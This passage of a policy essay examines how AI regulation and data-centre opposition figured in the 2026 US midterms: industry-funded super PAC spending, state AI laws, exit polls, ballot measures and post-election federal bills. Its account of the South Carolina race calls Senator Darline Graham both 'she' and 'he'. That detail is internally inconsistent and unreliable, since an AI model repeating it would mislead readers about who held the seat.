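Trump refused binding rules and called warnings about AI a "hoax". On 29 September he met technology executives at the White House, where Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Trump called the accord a "constitution", but nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor could still be useful if the companies let it see their most powerful systems and publish its findings.

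Several states had moved in opposite directions on AI regulation earlier in the year. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law, SB 5, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him in May to veto it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counts this among the industry's defeats. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act on 14 May with a version based on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, withdrew a bill that would have made companies publish safety plans and report incidents.

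The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both gone to court over Colorado's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), and the state rewrote it before any judge had ruled. Trump's December 2025 order could not repeal a state law, but lawsuits like the Justice Department's may have helped persuade Colorado to weaken its own.

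### Two networks with money from AI companies

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on the election. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums supporting or attacking candidates if it does not coordinate with them. One network, Leading the Future, wanted light national regulation that would override state laws. Its main donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. NDTV Profit reported the main results a few days after the vote.

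| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates who won | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

The opponents of strict regulation appeared to do much better, partly because Leading the Future gave much of its support to candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI. A group that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95 per cent chance of winning and eight who each had an even chance would expect 42 winners even if its support changed no votes. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, argues that such groups back likely winners partly to improve their win rates and partly to buy or reward loyalty.

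That loyalty is also uncertain. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI could "destroy our kids". In Florida the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and endorsed the kind of state regulation the network's donors oppose.

Public First also took money from the AI industry, so it was not a campaign by ordinary citizens against that industry. Its donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that the money does not go to elections. That condition has limited effect, because a gift for other work can free up money for campaigning. Amodei may sincerely fear the technology, but Anthropic could also benefit from rules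 that it already follows and its rivals do not. Public First's victories are therefore partly victories for one group of AI executives over another.

Together the two networks spent about $117 million, a small sum by the standards of American elections. Campaigns and outside groups had spent about $10 billion on advertising by mid-October, and Elon Musk alone put more than $445 million into the election.

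### The Bores primary

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and ran in the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, nearly a quarter of its total spending on the midterms.

Bores lost. Leading the Future could present this as a warning to other legislators, but *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) points out that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The network had defeated the author of a law it disliked without getting a friendlier member of Congress. The result is no better as evidence for Public First, whose candidate lost with almost twice as much money behind him.

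The defeat hurt Leading the Future in other ways. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped plans to donate another $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. Sledge found that by 29 October only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Voters can influence a super PAC they have never heard of if its donors think its support will harm the candidates it backs.

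A poll for Guardrails Action, a group that wants strict AI rules, suggests the donors had reason to worry. About three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said money from AI super PACs would make them less likely to support a candidate, Common Dreams reports. But 41 of Leading the Future's candidates won. Many were in safe seats, and voters may not have known who paid for the advertisements.

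### South Carolina

Leading the Future's allies spent heavily on one close general election race. Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, was defending a seat in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

Published figures for the AI money behind Graham differ. White gives nearly $4.1 million for the primary runoff and general election combined, while NDTV Profit gives more than $4.1 million. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler give $4.8 million in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, all of it spent in the final weeks by Building the Future, a new super PAC linked to the network, through two campaign arms. Different dates do not explain the gap, because White's smaller figure covers the longer period. White may have left out one of the two arms or missed some late filings. By every count, Graham had more than $4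 million in AI money behind him and still lost his Senate seat in a strongly Republican state.

Brad Carson of Public First said the result showed that "being pro-data center can't help you", but it is weaker evidence than he suggested. Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas, Kansas and Iowa, so Graham was one of many Republicans who lost in states their party usually wins. Andrews ran on a wide range of technology policies, including protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools. A voter could have chosen her for those policies, or because of petrol prices, without thinking about the danger of advanced AI.

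White also found that cryptocurrency and AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side, but more than $64 million of that was spent by cryptocurrency groups against Sherrod Brown in Ohio, so the total is weak evidence that AI companies did badly.

### Did AI decide the election?

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In NBC's exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called AI data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Together these make up the widely quoted 56 per cent. Some news reports changed "AI data centres" to "AI and data centres", which makes the result sound like a broader judgement on AI.

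The figure does not show that AI decided the election. Voters could call several issues crucial, and their answers don't show which party each issue led them to support. If 56 voters in every 100 call data centres a major factor, but 50 of them would have chosen the same party anyway, the issue changed at most six votes. CBS found many such voters among Republicans, most of whom opposed a local data centre but still voted for their party.

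The figure was much lower when voters had to name the most important issue facing the country. In an NBC poll before the election, 3 per cent named AI data centres. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counters that almost nobody would have named them in 2024, and that anger about data centres is partly anger about the cost of living, because people expect them to raise electricity prices. The cost-of-living explanation is plausible, but in the August survey more people mentioned the environment than bills.

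However, Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so Democrats gained little by attacking them. Alternatively, candidates in difficult races may have been more likely to try the message. Under either explanation, the advertising figures are not good evidence that the issue won votes.

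The AI networks' results fit a national swing better than a vote on AI policy. Most of the Republicans each network backed in the closest races lost. If voters had mainly been rewarding safety advocates, the Republicans whom Public First supported should have done better.

CBS News also found that voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats, and that most voters thought Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy and his attack on Iran was wrong. It called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump", and the exit polls support that view. Aidan Yao, an investment analyst, told Reuters that it looked more like a referendum on AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

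The strongest evidence that AI won Democrats some votes comes from the August survey. Among opponents of data centres, 48 per cent planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25 per cent for a Republican. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. But the survey was conducted only once, so it cannot show whether people opposed data centres before they decided how to vote. Trump had praised data centres and said that people who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have one. Some voters may have turned against data centres because they already disliked him.

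Ballot measures let people vote on data centres separately from parties. Ballotpedia and CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict data centres in ten states, and voters sided against the industry in all but one. Other trackers give slightly different totals because they define a restriction differently or stopped counting earlier. Organisers had chosen places where opposition was strong enough to get a measure on the ballot, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio, so the results may not represent the country. They still show that people will vote against data centres when asked directly. There was no comparable measure on training more powerful models.

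### The month after the election

Congress now had several new members with firm views on AI. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in California, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law, won one in Colorado. William Lawrence of Michigan won after opposing local data centres and calling for a pause on AI development. Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems.

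The old Congress still had several weeks left to sit, known as the lame-duck session. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. The legislation would address the concern voters could see on their electricity bills, but it would not restrict any AI model.

Both parties also supported tighter controls on AI chip exports to China, and by the start of December House leaders wanted them in the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) links the new momentum to a scandal over Nvidia's sales to China. Public fear of AI had little to do with that momentum. One version of the controls would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. It would slow China's AI companies but not America's, so it would not satisfy anyone who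 fears that superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it.

On 19 November Trahan announced changes to the FRONTIER Act that would limit federal preemption. Federal law would set a floor, so states could keep stricter rules but not weaker ones. Her new version would also make companies disclose and audit recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

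The industry was still far from accepting this at a panel in Washington on 1 December. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, wanted one national standard because companies could not easily follow different rules in fifty states. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state laws. Fiefia, the Utah Republican, thought Washington should handle catastrophic risks and leave most other matters to the states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he objected to the original three-year ban on new state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He plans to bring back the safety bill he withdrew earlier in the year.

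The Democrats had not agreed on who would lead their work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker of the House in January, had left open the possibility of a special AI panel, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to find out why and advise Congress. The caucus has no power to make rules, but it could help explain the next incident quickly.

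The president remains the main obstacle to a strong law. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation. Londono sees this as a chance for modest rules. Democrats can pass a bill in the House on their own, but in the Senate they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a veto, they need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to reach two-thirds of both chambers.

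### Applying the four tests to 2026

AI was more clearly a salient political issue in 2026 than in any earlier year. Few voters made it their top issue, but politicians came to believe that many cared about it, which few senior congressional staff had expected in spring. After the election Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, said members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of being on the wrong side of voters than of the industry's money.

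Politicians and lobbyists also cited voters openly, which Sunak and Newsom had hardly done. Casar called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Republicans drew a similar lesson. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the argument about beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". Joynes's comment is more telling because she works for companies and it went against her side, whereas Casar already wanted AI rules before the election.

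When rival explanations and what would otherwise have happened are tested, the influence of public opinion varies by decision. Public anger was probably decisive on data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he said it would stop issuing new permits for data centres, though some were still approved. That reversal is hard to explain without pressure from voters. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a full moratorium. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) says the Democrats who won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia had also taken a hard line on data centres.

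The effect of public concern on the White House accord is harder to judge. Trump thought the warnings were a hoax, so he would probably not have brought the companies together without the summer's incidents and the worry that followed. But some of the companies' leaders had called for a slowdown that month, and all six could sign because the accord did not bind them. Public concern may have led to the meeting without much affecting what the companies agreed to.

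The election may have changed the FRONTIER Act more than the incidents did. Trahan could consider dropping her Republican partner because her party would control the House in January. If Democrats won mainly because of prices and the war, AI safety advocates got a friendlier Congress for reasons that had little to do with AI. The July attack could still affect what that Congress writes, since Trahan's new version expands safety incident reporting. By early December, neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Sanders-Casar bill had become law.
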